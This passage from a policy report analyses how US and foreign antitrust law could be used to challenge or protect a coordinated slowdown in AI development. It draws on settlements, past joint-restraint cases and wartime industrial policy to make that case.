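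The administration and HPE describe these events differently. The department says Woodward and the division discussed the matter throughout the last two weeks, so the staff were not simply excluded. HPE says the division kept changing its mind about what it would accept and did not take the national security benefits seriously. The government might also have lost at trial. The merged company would have had about 27% of the market, below the 30% at which the Supreme Court has presumed harm, and HPE could argue that it would compete better with Cisco. The final settlement left out the investment plan, and HPE denies that there was a side deal. The staff may also have changed their view, since they may have recommended against suing at all in 2024.

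The episode shows that political appointees could take a case away from the division's leaders and settle it within days, after a company had made a national security argument. An adviser who wanted AI development to stay fast could use the same route to argue that a joint pause would help China. The episode does not prove that the settlement was corrupt, or even wrong.

But HPE's advisers wanted the government to end a case, and HPE, as the defendant, was happy to agree. To bring a case against an AI slowdown, political appointees would need lawyers willing to argue it and a judge to accept it. The settlement is therefore better evidence for politically directed leniency than for politically directed lawsuits.

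### What a judge can prevent

Congress passed the Tunney Act in 1974 after a similar scandal. President Nixon's Justice Department had let the conglomerate ITT keep an insurance company, amid accusations that ITT had offered to help pay for the Republican convention. Under the act, a judge must decide whether an antitrust settlement is in the public interest. The company has to disclose its contacts with officials, and the department has to disclose the alternatives it considered.

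On 12 August 2026, Judge Casey Pitts found that HPE had failed to disclose meetings with national security officials, and that the department had left out the alternatives. He approved the settlement anyway. He could not reject it just because he disliked how officials had reached it, and if he did, the department could drop the case and let the merger stand without conditions. *HPE settlement judge cites limited power to shape US DOJ antitrust settlements* (Kowarski, Eichelberger and May, 2026) explains that the department does not have to keep litigating when its compromise fails.

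The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* says the administration had threatened to dismiss the suit, while Pitts wrote only that it might do so. The Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that legal experts wonder whether the act still has any practical force. The act would not help much in an AI case anyway, because it applies only when the department settles. If developers gave up a pause as soon as an investigator contacted them, there would be no settlement for a judge to review.

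Judges have more power over a case that goes to trial. A president's wish for speed would not make a lawful agreement between developers illegal. But the developers would find it very hard to win by proving that the president had this wish. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who alleges selective prosecution must show that the government spared similar people and chose its target on a forbidden ground, such as race, religion or the exercise of a constitutional right. A defendant needs some evidence of this even to get the government's documents.

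AI developers would fail on both points. No other industry has agreed to slow down a technology like this, so they would have trouble finding a similar group that the government had chosen not to sue. And wanting AI to advance quickly is not a forbidden motive. AT&T had a more promising argument in 2018, when the Justice Department was trying to block its purchase of Time Warner, the owner of CNN. As a candidate, Trump had promised to block the deal, and he often attacked CNN's coverage. The judge still refused to order the department to disclose its communications with the White House, because AT&T had not shown that the government had singled it out. AT&T later won the case on ordinary antitrust grounds.

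Claiming retaliation for speech is a more useful defence. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten enforcement to punish or suppress views they dislike. If an official investigated Anthropic because Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown, the company could rely on that ruling. Anthropic has already persuaded a federal court in California that one of the Pentagon's measures against it was unlawful retaliation. The defence would protect what developers say about pacing, but not an agreement to pace development.

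### Congress, the states and foreign authorities

Congress cannot restore the FTC commissioners' old protection, but the Congressional Research Service suggests that it could take back some of the agency's powers, or require a supermajority of commissioners to approve an action so that a president's party could not act alone. A president would probably veto such a law. The Senate can get results faster by withholding consent to appointments. The Washington Examiner's *Senate confirms Todd Blanche as attorney general before August break* reports that Blanche was confirmed 50 to 49, after days of negotiating assurances for senators who wanted to end the Justice Department's "anti-weaponization" fund. A few senators could ask a nominee for a similar promise about AI safety cooperation. But a president can leave a post to an acting official, and Woodward's oversight of the division did not require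 a new Senate vote.

State attorneys general can bring antitrust cases without federal approval. In March 2026, the Justice Department abruptly settled its case against the concert company Live Nation, but the states continued and won a jury verdict, FGS Global reports. The department also cleared the Paramount merger, but states sued over it and later settled, according to Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot*. In the HPE case, Pitts pointed out that the states could still bring their own challenge. If a president tried to speed up AI by letting two developers merge into a national champion, the states might therefore sue over the merger.

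A president who wanted to permit a slowdown would have the same problem. Texas, or the subscribers who brought *Buist*, could sue over a pause that the Justice Department had promised not to challenge, and even section 708 would give the companies only a defence. Independent plaintiffs therefore limit a president's leniency, whatever its purpose. They strengthen a president who wants to stop a slowdown, because they can bring their own cases but cannot block the government's.

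The states could resist such a president more effectively by passing laws. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), federal antitrust law has not applied to restraints that a state itself imposes. If California required developers to wait 60 days between training runs, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. The federal government could still challenge the law on other grounds, or ask Congress to override it.

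Foreign authorities also act independently. The European Union's treaty specifically forbids agreements that "limit or control" technical development, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The Commission can act against American companies whose agreement affects European customers, even if the United States has exempted that agreement. European law allows some agreements that bring customers a fair share of the benefits, so a slowdown would not necessarily be illegal there. But the Commission cannot stop an American lawsuit that it thinks is political.

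### The power to win and the power to delay

A president's control is greatest before a case reaches court. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed the FTC to investigate merely because it suspects a violation, or even just to make sure there is none. A company can ask a judge to block a demand for documents, but judges usually enforce demands that are relevant and reasonably specific. In August 2025, however, a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on Musk's social network.

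The government can impose a long delay even when it gains little or loses the case. HPE waited 17 months between agreeing to buy Juniper and settling with the government. AT&T waited 20 months to complete its purchase of Time Warner, although it won the trial.

Merging companies have to wait while officials investigate them, but developers could continue a pause until a judge ordered them to end it. However, each extra month would add to the damages they might owe customers, so their lawyers would probably advise them to resume training before contesting the case. If they did, the government would have ended the slowdown without proving that it was illegal.

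Such an investigation could also leave little public trace. The public learned about HPE's lobbyists because the department had sued and then needed a judge to approve the settlement, which allowed the states to demand evidence. The department's 2019 investigation of carmakers never went to court. If officials investigated AI developers and quietly closed the investigation once training had resumed, no judge would ask who had requested it.

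## Past antitrust cases against firms that held back together

Antitrust enforcers have never challenged a pause in AI development, but they have pursued firms in other industries for jointly holding something back. In two of the four closest cases, carmakers delayed or limited equipment that would have reduced air pollution. In the third, carmakers accepted a stricter emissions standard, and in the fourth, investors allegedly pressed coal companies to produce less. Enforcers therefore have precedents for challenging joint restraint whether it harms the public or protects it.

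### Carmakers that held back pollution controls

In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to work together on pollution controls and share their patents without charge. On 10 January 1969, ten days before President Johnson left office, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time magazine reported that the department accused them of "hindering and delaying" the controls since at least 1953.

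The department argued that the companies had promised not to get ahead of one another. If one carmaker fitted a good device early, regulators could make the rest do the same, so each had a reason to want everyone to wait. According to the complaint, the companies agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 models before fitting cars sold outside California with a device that recycled leaking engine gases. They could have done it a year sooner, and some were willing to. In 1964, they allegedly agreed to tell California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. The state then approved devices from independent makers, and the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

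The carmakers denied that they had conspired. They had cooperated openly, and the department sued them even though, as Time noted, the federal government had encouraged them to work together on the problem.

No court decided who was right, because the Nixon administration settled the case with a consent decree in October 1969. The City of New York tried to intervene, since a trial might have helped it claim damages, but the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) ruled against it. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, other plaintiffs asked for an order making the companies add pollution controls to older cars. They failed because cleaning up old cars would not have restored competition.

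Besides forbidding joint delay, the decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators on safety and emissions standards, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). Competitors may normally lobby together, so the carmakers gave up a right to settle the case. A similar settlement with AI developers could stop them from exchanging test results or jointly asking for regulation, even if a court would have allowed both.

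These restrictions were also hard to remove. The Justice Department later agreed to let them lapse, but in 1981 a judge withdrew his approval because the parties had not followed the Tunney Act. They then obtained a *Modified Final Judgment* (1982).

The suit shows little sign of a political motive, since clean air and competition were both reasons to bring it. Critics complained instead that the government was too lenient. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader points out in *Smelly Business* that the Johnson administration decided against criminal charges before the Nixon administration settled.

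The European Commission brought a similar case half a century later, and this time the companies acknowledged their part. Between June 2009 and October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held frequent technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021). Their cars sprayed a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. A bigger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly between refills but takes up space. The companies agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. Each could then be fairly sure that no rival would clean exhaust better than the law required.

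The EU treaty bans agreements that limit technical development, so the Commission did not have to prove that the cars were dirtier as a result. La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules* reports that the Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW about €373 million in July 2021. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. BMW settled too, but maintained that the talks had not influenced its products. The law firm Kramer Levin describes the decision as the Commission's first against an agreement on technical development. The Commission took 20% off every fine, partly because the companies had no earlier case to guide them.

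It also said the case showed how competition enforcement could "contribute to the Green Deal", the EU's climate programme, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. That suggests officials welcomed the environmental benefit, but it may not have been their reason for acting, since they would presumably have objected to a similar agreement about headlamps.

The closest AI equivalent would be an agreement among developers not to test their models more thoroughly than the law requires. Developers that draft a common safety standard should therefore leave each company free to exceed it.

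### The 2019 investigation of four carmakers

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced that they had agreed with California to make cleaner cars than the Trump administration wanted to require. Their cars could average 50 miles per gallon by 2026, compared with 40 under the administration's plan, according to The Hill's *DOJ whistleblower*. On 21 August, Trump criticised the deal in a series of tweets. The next day, the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation.

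The department suspected that the four had made an agreement with one another as well as with California. If they had, each could sell cleaner and perhaps more expensive cars without worrying that the other three would undercut it. In a newspaper article that September, Makan Delrahim, who then ran the Antitrust Division, argued that a popular goal does not excuse collusion.

That is a correct statement of the law, but the companies had two good defences. Restraints that a state imposes are immune from antitrust law, and companies have a right to lobby together. The immunity might not have covered them, because they had accepted California's terms voluntarily, without a statute requiring it.

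John Elias, a career lawyer at the department, described the investigation to the House Judiciary Committee in June 2020. In his *Testimony of John W. Elias* (2020), he said he had already asked the department's inspector general to review it as a possible abuse of authority. PYMNTS quotes him as saying that on the day after the tweets, the division's political leaders told staff to open the investigation, and that the idea came from policy staff who did not normally handle such cases. BloombergQuint's *DOJ Blasted for Probing Carmakers a Day After Angry Trump Tweets* reports that the paperwork was hurried and that staff had reviewed only part of the public information about the deal. Elias said the career staff who examined the deal "saw some very obvious defenses".

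The department denied that politics had played a role. According to Transport Topics' *DOJ Defends Autos Probe Ahead of House Inquiry on Enforcement*, the department wrote to Senator Sheldon Whitehouse five days before the hearing, saying it had a legitimate legal basis to believe the companies had violated antitrust law. It agreed with him that outside political interference "must never govern law enforcement efforts".

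The timing is the most striking sign that the department may have opened the investigation to protect Trump's emissions plan. The carmakers had announced their deal almost a month earlier, so the department could have acted then if the deal itself had alarmed it. The career staff's doubts also suggest this motive. The documents are less conclusive. The memo that opened the investigation confirms the date, but no published memo gives protecting the plan as the reason.

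Whether the department enforced the law selectively is harder to judge. In October 2019, General Motors, Toyota and other carmakers joined the administration's side in a lawsuit over California's powers, and the department is not known to have investigated them. But competitors may lawfully go to court together, so the two groups were not in the same position.

On this evidence, the investigation of the carmakers is the best American precedent for antitrust enforcement with a political purpose. Elias also complained about ten full-scale reviews of mergers between cannabis companies, which he said did not meet the usual criteria for an investigation. If he was right, the carmakers were not the only companies the division investigated without a good antitrust reason.

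The investigation achieved little. The Hill reports that it collapsed in October 2019, when the carmakers told the department that each had signed its own deal with California. The department closed the investigation in February 2020 without bringing a case, and that August California finalised agreements with all four companies and Volvo. The investigation may have discouraged other carmakers from joining. The New York Times had reported in August 2019 that Mercedes-Benz was about to join, but it was not among the five. It may have had other reasons for staying out.

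AI developers could copy the carmakers by each signing a separate contract with California. That would carry less antitrust risk than signing matching contracts with a private auditor, because the state would be acting as a government. But California would have to set the terms itself. If the developers first agreed among themselves how slowly to develop AI and then asked the state to sign, an enforcer could still challenge the earlier agreement.

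### *Texas v. BlackRock*

In November 2024, eleven states led by Texas sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the world's largest asset managers, which invest other people's money. Two more states joined in January 2025. The three firms own shares in nine competing coal producers, and their combined stake in each of seven of these is between about 25% and 34%. The states accuse the firms of agreeing to use those shares to make the producers mine less coal.

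The states have no document in which the firms agree to do this, and rely partly on the firms' membership in climate alliances. All three joined the Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative, and BlackRock and State Street also joined Climate Action 100+. BlackRock and State Street then voted against some coal company directors, and Vanguard held meetings with coal executives.

The *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas sets out the states' figures. Between 2019 and 2022, the price of coal from the southern Powder River Basin, a large mining region, rose 21%. Producers in which the firms owned shares cut output by 18%, while privately held producers in the same market raised theirs by 6%.

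The contrast with private producers is suggestive, since they faced the same prices. But the asset managers argue that the comparison should start in 2020, because the pandemic cut output sharply that year and it then rose through 2022. Their main defence, according to Fidelity's *BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street ask court to dismiss US antitrust lawsuit*, is that the states give no example of any of them telling a coal company to produce less. BlackRock also says coal output fell because power plants had been buying less for years, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

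In May 2025, the Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement supporting the states' reading of the law. The Justice Department called it the agencies' first formal statement in federal court on what common shareholdings mean for antitrust. In the FTC's announcement, Ferguson said the agency was carrying out the administration's mission to "unleash American energy dominance, protect coal" and stop the left from corrupting financial markets.

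Antitrust law does not ordinarily aim to protect coal, but Ferguson also made the more usual complaint that the firms had taken money from consumers. The legal argument does not depend on his politics either. Several leading antitrust scholars had already argued that investors who own shares in competing companies can weaken competition, so a less political agency might have filed much the same brief. Even so, Ferguson's words are the clearest public example of an antitrust chief linking a case to an industry that the president wants to promote, and he still led the FTC when Amodei asked for a waiver.

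On 1 August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let the antitrust claims proceed. At that stage he had to assume that the states' factual allegations were true. He found it "a close call" whether the firms had an agreement, because joining a climate alliance is a promise to the public and not necessarily to the other members. But BlackRock and Vanguard had joined one on the same day, and State Street a few weeks later. He also counted the firms' shared moral concern about climate change as a motive to conspire, writing that "even well-intentioned moral motives are no excuse for antitrust violations".

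A judge who reasoned this way about AI could treat the developers' shared fear of catastrophe as evidence that they agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs in *Buist* can likewise point out that other companies' leaders endorsed Amodei's essay on the day he published it. But Kernodle's ruling does not bind the California court that is hearing *Buist*. And the asset managers had voted their shares after joining the alliances, whereas nobody has shown that an AI developer delayed a model after its leader's post.

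Kernodle distinguished the climate alliances, whose members had made commitments, from the trade association in *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988). That association let manufacturers put its logo on equipment that met its quality standards, and a federal appeals court refused to apply the per se rule to it. Companies could still sell equipment without the logo, and customers could still buy it. A voluntary safety label for AI models would resemble the logo, so the distinction would help developers that used one, unless they also promised not to release unlabelled models.

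Vanguard settled in February 2026, denying that it had broken the law but agreeing to pay $29.5 million, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. For five years, it will not press any company to reduce its carbon emissions or join an organisation that advocates specific output or emissions targets. Like the smog decree, this settlement restricts what a company may advocate as well as what it may agree to.

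Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026) reports that State Street still calls the suit baseless. Both remaining firms have asked Kernodle to dismiss the claims based on electricity bills, arguing that too many other companies stand between their investments and a household's bill. They filed their last arguments on this by early May, and by early December news outlets had reported no ruling or further settlement.

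The threat of litigation had an effect long before Kernodle ruled. *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026) reports that BlackRock largely stepped back from Climate Action 100+ in early 2024, citing legal considerations, and that State Street left at the same time. The states sued nine months later. The firms also faced political pressure unrelated to antitrust, including a 2021 Texas law that barred state bodies from doing business with firms that avoided fossil fuels. Antitrust risk was therefore probably only part of the reason they withdrew.

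BlackRock has since repaired its relations with Texas. Bernd (2026), in *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid*, reports that the state has taken the company off its blacklist, and that in May BlackRock's chief executive joined the governor to announce a $30 million gift for training electricians. Texas has still continued the suit. This is some evidence that the case is more than a way to punish a political opponent, though the attorney general, who runs the case, is elected separately from the governor.

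### Which case an AI slowdown resembles

| Case | Alleged agreement | Likely effect on outsiders | Outcome | Evidence of political motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smog (1969)** | Delay pollution controls | Dirtier air | Consent decree | Little |
| **California deal (2019)** | Accept stricter emissions limits together | Cleaner air | Closed without a case | Strong |
| **German diesels (2021)** | Clean exhaust no better than the law required | Dirtier air | €875 million in fines | Officials welcomed a climate benefit |
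| **Coal (since 2024)** | Press producers to cut output | Cleaner air, if output fell | One settlement; two firms still contesting it | Strong for the federal filing |

A coordinated AI slowdown would most resemble the smog case in form, because direct competitors would be agreeing on when to introduce something new. Its purpose would be closer to that of the coal case, because the developers would be holding back a product they think endangers other people. An American judge would probably care more about the form, since the engineers' case makes it hard to justify a restraint by arguing that competition is dangerous. An enforcer who wanted developers to keep racing could therefore use the theory of the smog case, even though that case was meant to protect the public from pollution.

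The smog case differs from an AI slowdown in who gains from the delay. Pollution controls cost carmakers money and mostly helped people who had not bought the car, so the companies profited from waiting and the public bore the harm. Customers want to buy better AI models, so a developer that delays one gives up revenue, though it also postpones the cost of training the next model. If the developers are right about the danger, the delay benefits people outside the market.

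Someone who expects AI to cure diseases would reject this distinction, because they would see the delayed model, like a pollution control, as something the public needs and a cartel is withholding. Whether the smog or the coal comparison fits therefore depends on how dangerous the model is, and officials and developers disagree about that.

The coal comparison has a different weakness. Coal has a market price and can be counted in tonnes, so the states could at least offer figures, which would be much harder for the subscribers in *Buist*. Michigan had a similar problem when it sued oil companies for allegedly conspiring to delay the move to clean energy, a theory much like that of the smog case. Law360's *Oil Cos. Escape Mich. Climate Change Antitrust Suit* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge ruled that Michigan's claims were not valid antitrust claims. According to *Court Nixes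 Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil* (Drugmand, 2026), the judge was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused people to pay too much for energy.

The California deal resembles a safety standard more than a slowdown. The carmakers could still sell as many cars as they wanted and introduce new ones whenever they were ready. The deal is a useful example for AI developers that want to run the same tests before release, but not for those that want to train their next models more slowly.

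### Restraints that enforcers allowed

In the late 1990s, companies with more than 95% of European washing-machine sales agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient machines. The European Commission found that the agreement restricted competition because it removed some of the cheapest machines from the shops, but exempted it in a decision published in 2000. The Commission expected buyers to recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, and estimated that the benefit to society from lower pollution was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

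When the European Commission exempted an agreement among manufacturers to withdraw inferior washing machines, it counted benefits to people who were not buying one, which American courts have generally refused to do. The decision is therefore the best precedent for a European exemption for AI safety. But the buyers also saved money, while an AI subscriber might gain little from a slowdown except a smaller chance of disaster. The manufacturers also did not agree to delay better machines, so the decision supports a ban on unsafe models more clearly than a limit on the pace of development.

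When the Commission fined the German carmakers, it also told them that some of their joint work was lawful, namely agreeing on a standard opening for filling AdBlue tanks and developing shared software to control the dose. An enforcer can thus punish an agreement to limit a technology without discouraging all joint work on it.

In 1969, US cigarette companies made a request to Congress much like Amodei's. They offered to stop together all advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust suits. Each had been reluctant to stop alone for fear of losing customers to the others. Congress instead banned the advertisements by law from January 1971, so antitrust officials never had to decide whether to allow a private agreement.

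### What the cases show about frequency and speed

These four cases show that enforcers can challenge firms for holding back together even when the purpose is to protect the public, and that officials can open an investigation the day after a president complains. They cannot show how often this happens, because they were chosen for their resemblance to an AI slowdown. Estimating that would require a list of every time competitors held something back for safety, including the times no enforcer challenged them.

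Such a list would be hard to compile because companies rarely publicise agreements that might be illegal, and agencies often close investigations without announcing them. Without Elias's testimony, outsiders would know much less about how the 2019 investigation began. The two cases with the strongest evidence of political motive both involve officials appointed by Trump. That may mean his administrations are unusually willing to use antitrust in this way, or only that their officials are more open than most about their reasons.

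The cases are also poor evidence that antitrust enforcement speeds up technological progress. American carmakers fitted catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to most of their 1975 models, six years after the smog decree. But a 1970 law required them to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90%, and this probably hurried them much more than the decree's ban on jointly delaying the technology.

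## What wartime and industrial policy show about antitrust and speed

A government that urgently wants a technology can sue companies for holding it back or promise not to sue them for working on it together. The Roosevelt administration did both within a week in March 1942.

### O'Keefe's eleven episodes

O'Keefe's survey of how national security has influenced American antitrust gives some idea of which approach is more common. He searched legal scholarship and court decisions for episodes where other writers had discussed that influence at length. For each, he recorded whether security and economic considerations conflicted, which prevailed, and whether the president took part. He found a conflict in seven of the eleven episodes.

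| Episode | What security or foreign policy officials mainly wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Railways (1943)** | No price-fixing charges against companies vital to the war | The government dropped the charges |
| **Oil cartel (1952)** | Leniency, to protect Western oil supplies | A criminal inquiry became a civil case, which ended in settlements and dismissals |
| **United Fruit (1953)** | Leniency, to protect American interests in Guatemala | A delay, then a modest settlement |
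| **Uranium cartel (1972)** | Probably leniency towards allied countries' producers | A $40,000 fine for one American company |
| **AT&T (1974)** | Dismissal of the case | The break-up went ahead |
| **Transatlantic flights (1984)** | An end to an inquiry that had angered Britain | President Reagan stopped it |
| **Defence mergers (2015)** | Power for the Pentagon to block more mergers | The Pentagon withdrew its proposal |

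In six of these seven conflicts, the officials mainly wanted the government to treat companies more leniently, and in five of those six they largely succeeded. In the other, over the Pentagon's 2015 proposal, they mainly wanted tougher treatment, and they dropped the proposal after the antitrust agencies objected.

O'Keefe also found that security usually prevailed in the conflicts up to 1972, but economic considerations prevailed in two of the three after that. He suggests this is partly because lawyers and judges came to think antitrust should deal only with economic harm, and partly because the Cold War ended. If the end of the Cold War mattered, the trend could reverse as rivalry with China grows. The president took part in five of the seven conflicts, so a president who cared about the pace of AI would have plenty of precedent for getting involved.

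Most of these episodes were about diplomacy or supplies, and only a few involved a technology that officials wanted sooner. The best example of such a technology is synthetic rubber, where O'Keefe found no conflict between security and economics.

### Synthetic rubber

In the late 1920s, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the German chemical company IG Farben agreed to stay out of each other's main businesses and to share patents where oil and chemistry overlapped, including patents on synthetic rubber. Standard later gave IG Farben the technical knowledge to make butyl, a synthetic rubber Standard had developed. IG Farben eventually handed over its American patents for another type, Buna, but the Nazi government would not let it explain how to make the rubber. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Japan cut the United States off from its main source of natural rubber, and American companies urgently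 needed a substitute they had never made in large quantities.

The Justice Department took action against Standard under the Sherman Act, and the company accepted a consent decree on 25 March 1942. The decree required Standard to break off relations with IG Farben and to let anyone who asked use the rubber patents without paying royalties for the rest of the war. American production of synthetic rubber rose from about 22,000 tons in 1942 to more than 750,000 tons in 1944.

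The decree probably deserves little of the credit. Time reported that the American owners of the patents had already pooled them on 19 December 1941, largely because of "nudges" from the Justice Department. The threat of enforcement therefore seems to have opened the patents three months before the decree. The government also paid for most of the factories, and by the summer of 1942 the main problem was a shortage of butadiene, an ingredient of Buna. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, reproduces a July 1942 memorandum in which Thurman Arnold, the head of the Antitrust Division, warned that the finished plants at Goodyear and Goodrich could run at only 10% of capacity for lack of butadiene.

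Sharing the patents did not make companies eager to improve the technology either. The government covered butadiene producers' costs and paid them a fixed royalty per pound, which they had to share with the owners of any patents they used. A company that adopted a rival's better process would therefore lose part of its royalty and gain nothing from the lower costs. Companies also had to request technical information through a single adviser, who had two other part-time jobs.

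Antitrust law may even have delayed synthetic rubber before the war. In January 1940, Standard proposed a joint company with the tyre makers, keeping 51% for itself. It abandoned the plan three months later, "ostensibly" because it feared an antitrust case, according to Solo. He thinks this was the only chance the United States ever had to develop a general-purpose synthetic rubber industry privately. But Standard had other reasons to give up, since the government had refused to promise it any money and natural rubber was still cheaper.

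### The wartime suspension of antitrust cases

On 20 March 1942, five days before the rubber decree, Roosevelt approved a procedure for postponing antitrust cases that might interfere with the war. O'Keefe describes the two decisions as a compromise that let the Justice Department pursue Standard while the president suspended other investigations. The government had already moved in this direction in 1941, when, according to Time, Attorney General Robert Jackson gave an assurance to industry committees approved by the government's production office, although Arnold was wary of letting businessmen confer.

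Under the new procedure, the War and Navy Departments could have a case postponed until the war ended. A lawyer who later spent decades in the Antitrust Division recalled that they did this about 25 times. The suspension lasted until 30 June 1945. The government also paused the legal deadlines for bringing these cases, so companies could still face charges afterwards, and some did.

Supporters of postponement argued that lawsuits took up the time of executives and engineers needed for war production. That is plausible for the chemical company du Pont, a defendant in five of the postponed cases, but much less so for the Hawaiian pineapple industry, which also escaped an investigation. The journalist I.F. Stone complained at the time that corporate lawyers and bankers who had joined the War and Navy Departments were suspending the law for their former clients. Arnold resigned in 1943 after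 the government blocked his attempt to prosecute the railways.

American factories produced enormous quantities of weapons during these years, but they also had guaranteed orders and government money. Nobody seems to have measured how much the suspension of antitrust cases contributed.

### The Bell settlements

The Bell System, a telephone monopoly, gives better evidence of how antitrust enforcement affects technology. Its parent company, AT&T, owned most of the country's local telephone companies, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research centre Bell Labs, where scientists invented the transistor. In 1949, the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T.

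The Defense Department opposed the suit because it relied on Bell Labs for military research. With the department's support, Bell got the case frozen in early 1952 because of the Korean War. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, later wrote that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In January 1956, the Justice Department settled without a break-up. Bell had to license its existing patents, mostly without charge, and stay out of businesses other than telecommunications.

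This opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired patents in the country. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect by comparing patents that Bell had obtained before the lawsuit with other companies' patents from the same years and technical fields, which inventors had cited equally often before 1949. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so citations are a rough measure of further innovation. Over five years, other companies' citations of the Bell patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) puts the value of the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion.

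Start-ups and individual inventors contributed most of this increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, older companies. But Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones, so a rival could use Bell's inventions but had few customers for what it made. The benefits came in other fields, such as electronics. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the lawsuit had allowed the commercial chip industry "to really get started" in the United States.

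The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and the Defense Department once more objected. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called AT&T's network the most important one serving the country's strategic forces and urged the attorney general to drop the case. William Baxter, who ran the Antitrust Division, refused, and Reagan supported him. In January 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became independent two years later.

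*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates that after the break-up, American inventors obtained about 19% more patents in the affected telecommunications technologies than trends in similar fields would suggest. The plausible range is 7 to 31%, and the central estimate amounts to 1,065 extra patents a year. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but the number of its most important inventions did not fall. Research spending in the industry also rose, which suggests that companies were doing more than filing extra patents.

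Some people still see the break-up as a strategic mistake. An article in the Network Law Review says the decline of Bell Labs was bad for American technological leadership, even though competition gave customers cheaper long-distance calls and better devices. The patent figures cannot settle this disagreement, because Watzinger and Schnitzer's main estimates end in 1990 and the most valuable basic research may take decades to pay off. They also worked on the earlier Bell study, so checks of both results by other economists would be useful.

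Both Bell cases suggest that antitrust enforcement can speed up a strategic technology. But they are poor evidence that governments use it for that purpose, since the defence officials who cared most about the technology opposed both suits.

The results may not apply to AI either. Bell was a monopoly that shut out its rivals, whereas the leading AI developers already compete closely. They also depend less on patents than on chips and unpublished methods, so a similar settlement would have to make them share those methods. That might help many small companies build on existing AI, but it might also give the leaders less reason to hurry, as in Gan's model.

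### SEMATECH

In the 1980s, Japanese companies overtook American ones in the world market for computer chips, and the Pentagon worried about depending on foreign suppliers. In 1987, fourteen American chip makers formed SEMATECH to improve their manufacturing methods together. The 1984 law on joint research reduced the antitrust risk of doing this. The government gave the consortium about $100 million a year until 1996, and its members contributed a similar amount.

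SEMATECH met its main technical target in 1993, when it showed it could make chips with 0.35-micron features using only American equipment. American companies regained their lead in worldwide chip sales around the same time. But they had also benefited from a trade agreement with Japan and strong demand for Intel's processors, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery was due to SEMATECH.

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that joining SEMATECH had led companies to cut their total research spending by about 9%. They thought this was most likely because members no longer had to duplicate one another's work, which would mean each dollar bought more progress. Companies may instead have tried less hard once they were not competing on manufacturing methods. A government that encourages joint research to speed up a technology cannot be sure that companies will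 spend the savings on going faster.

### The contest over fighter engines

A government that buys a technology can also pay to keep two suppliers in business, without suing anyone. In the 1970s, Pratt & Whitney made the only engine for the US Air Force's two main new fighters, the F-15 and F-16. The engine sometimes stalled in flight and wore out sooner than expected, and the Air Force thought the company was slow to fix these problems. In 1979, the Air Force began paying General Electric to adapt a bomber engine as an alternative. In February 1984, it gave General Electric 75% of the next year's order. The two companies then competed each year for a share of the work.

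Both engines improved quickly. By the early 1990s, each company was selling a version with about 29,000 pounds of thrust, compared with about 24,000 for Pratt & Whitney's original. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported Air Force figures for the first four years of the contest. They showed savings of nearly 30% on buying engines and about 16% on running them, or 21% over the engines' lifetimes.

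These savings are disputed because nobody knows what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a rival. It was already working on a more durable engine at the government's expense, so some of the improvement might have come anyway. The Air Force also had to pay to develop and maintain a second design.

The same argument came up again when Congress considered a second engine for the F-35 fighter. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, estimated that competition would have to cut production costs by 40% to recover the extra investment. It thought a cut of 11 to 18% was more realistic. The Pentagon cancelled the second engine in 2011.

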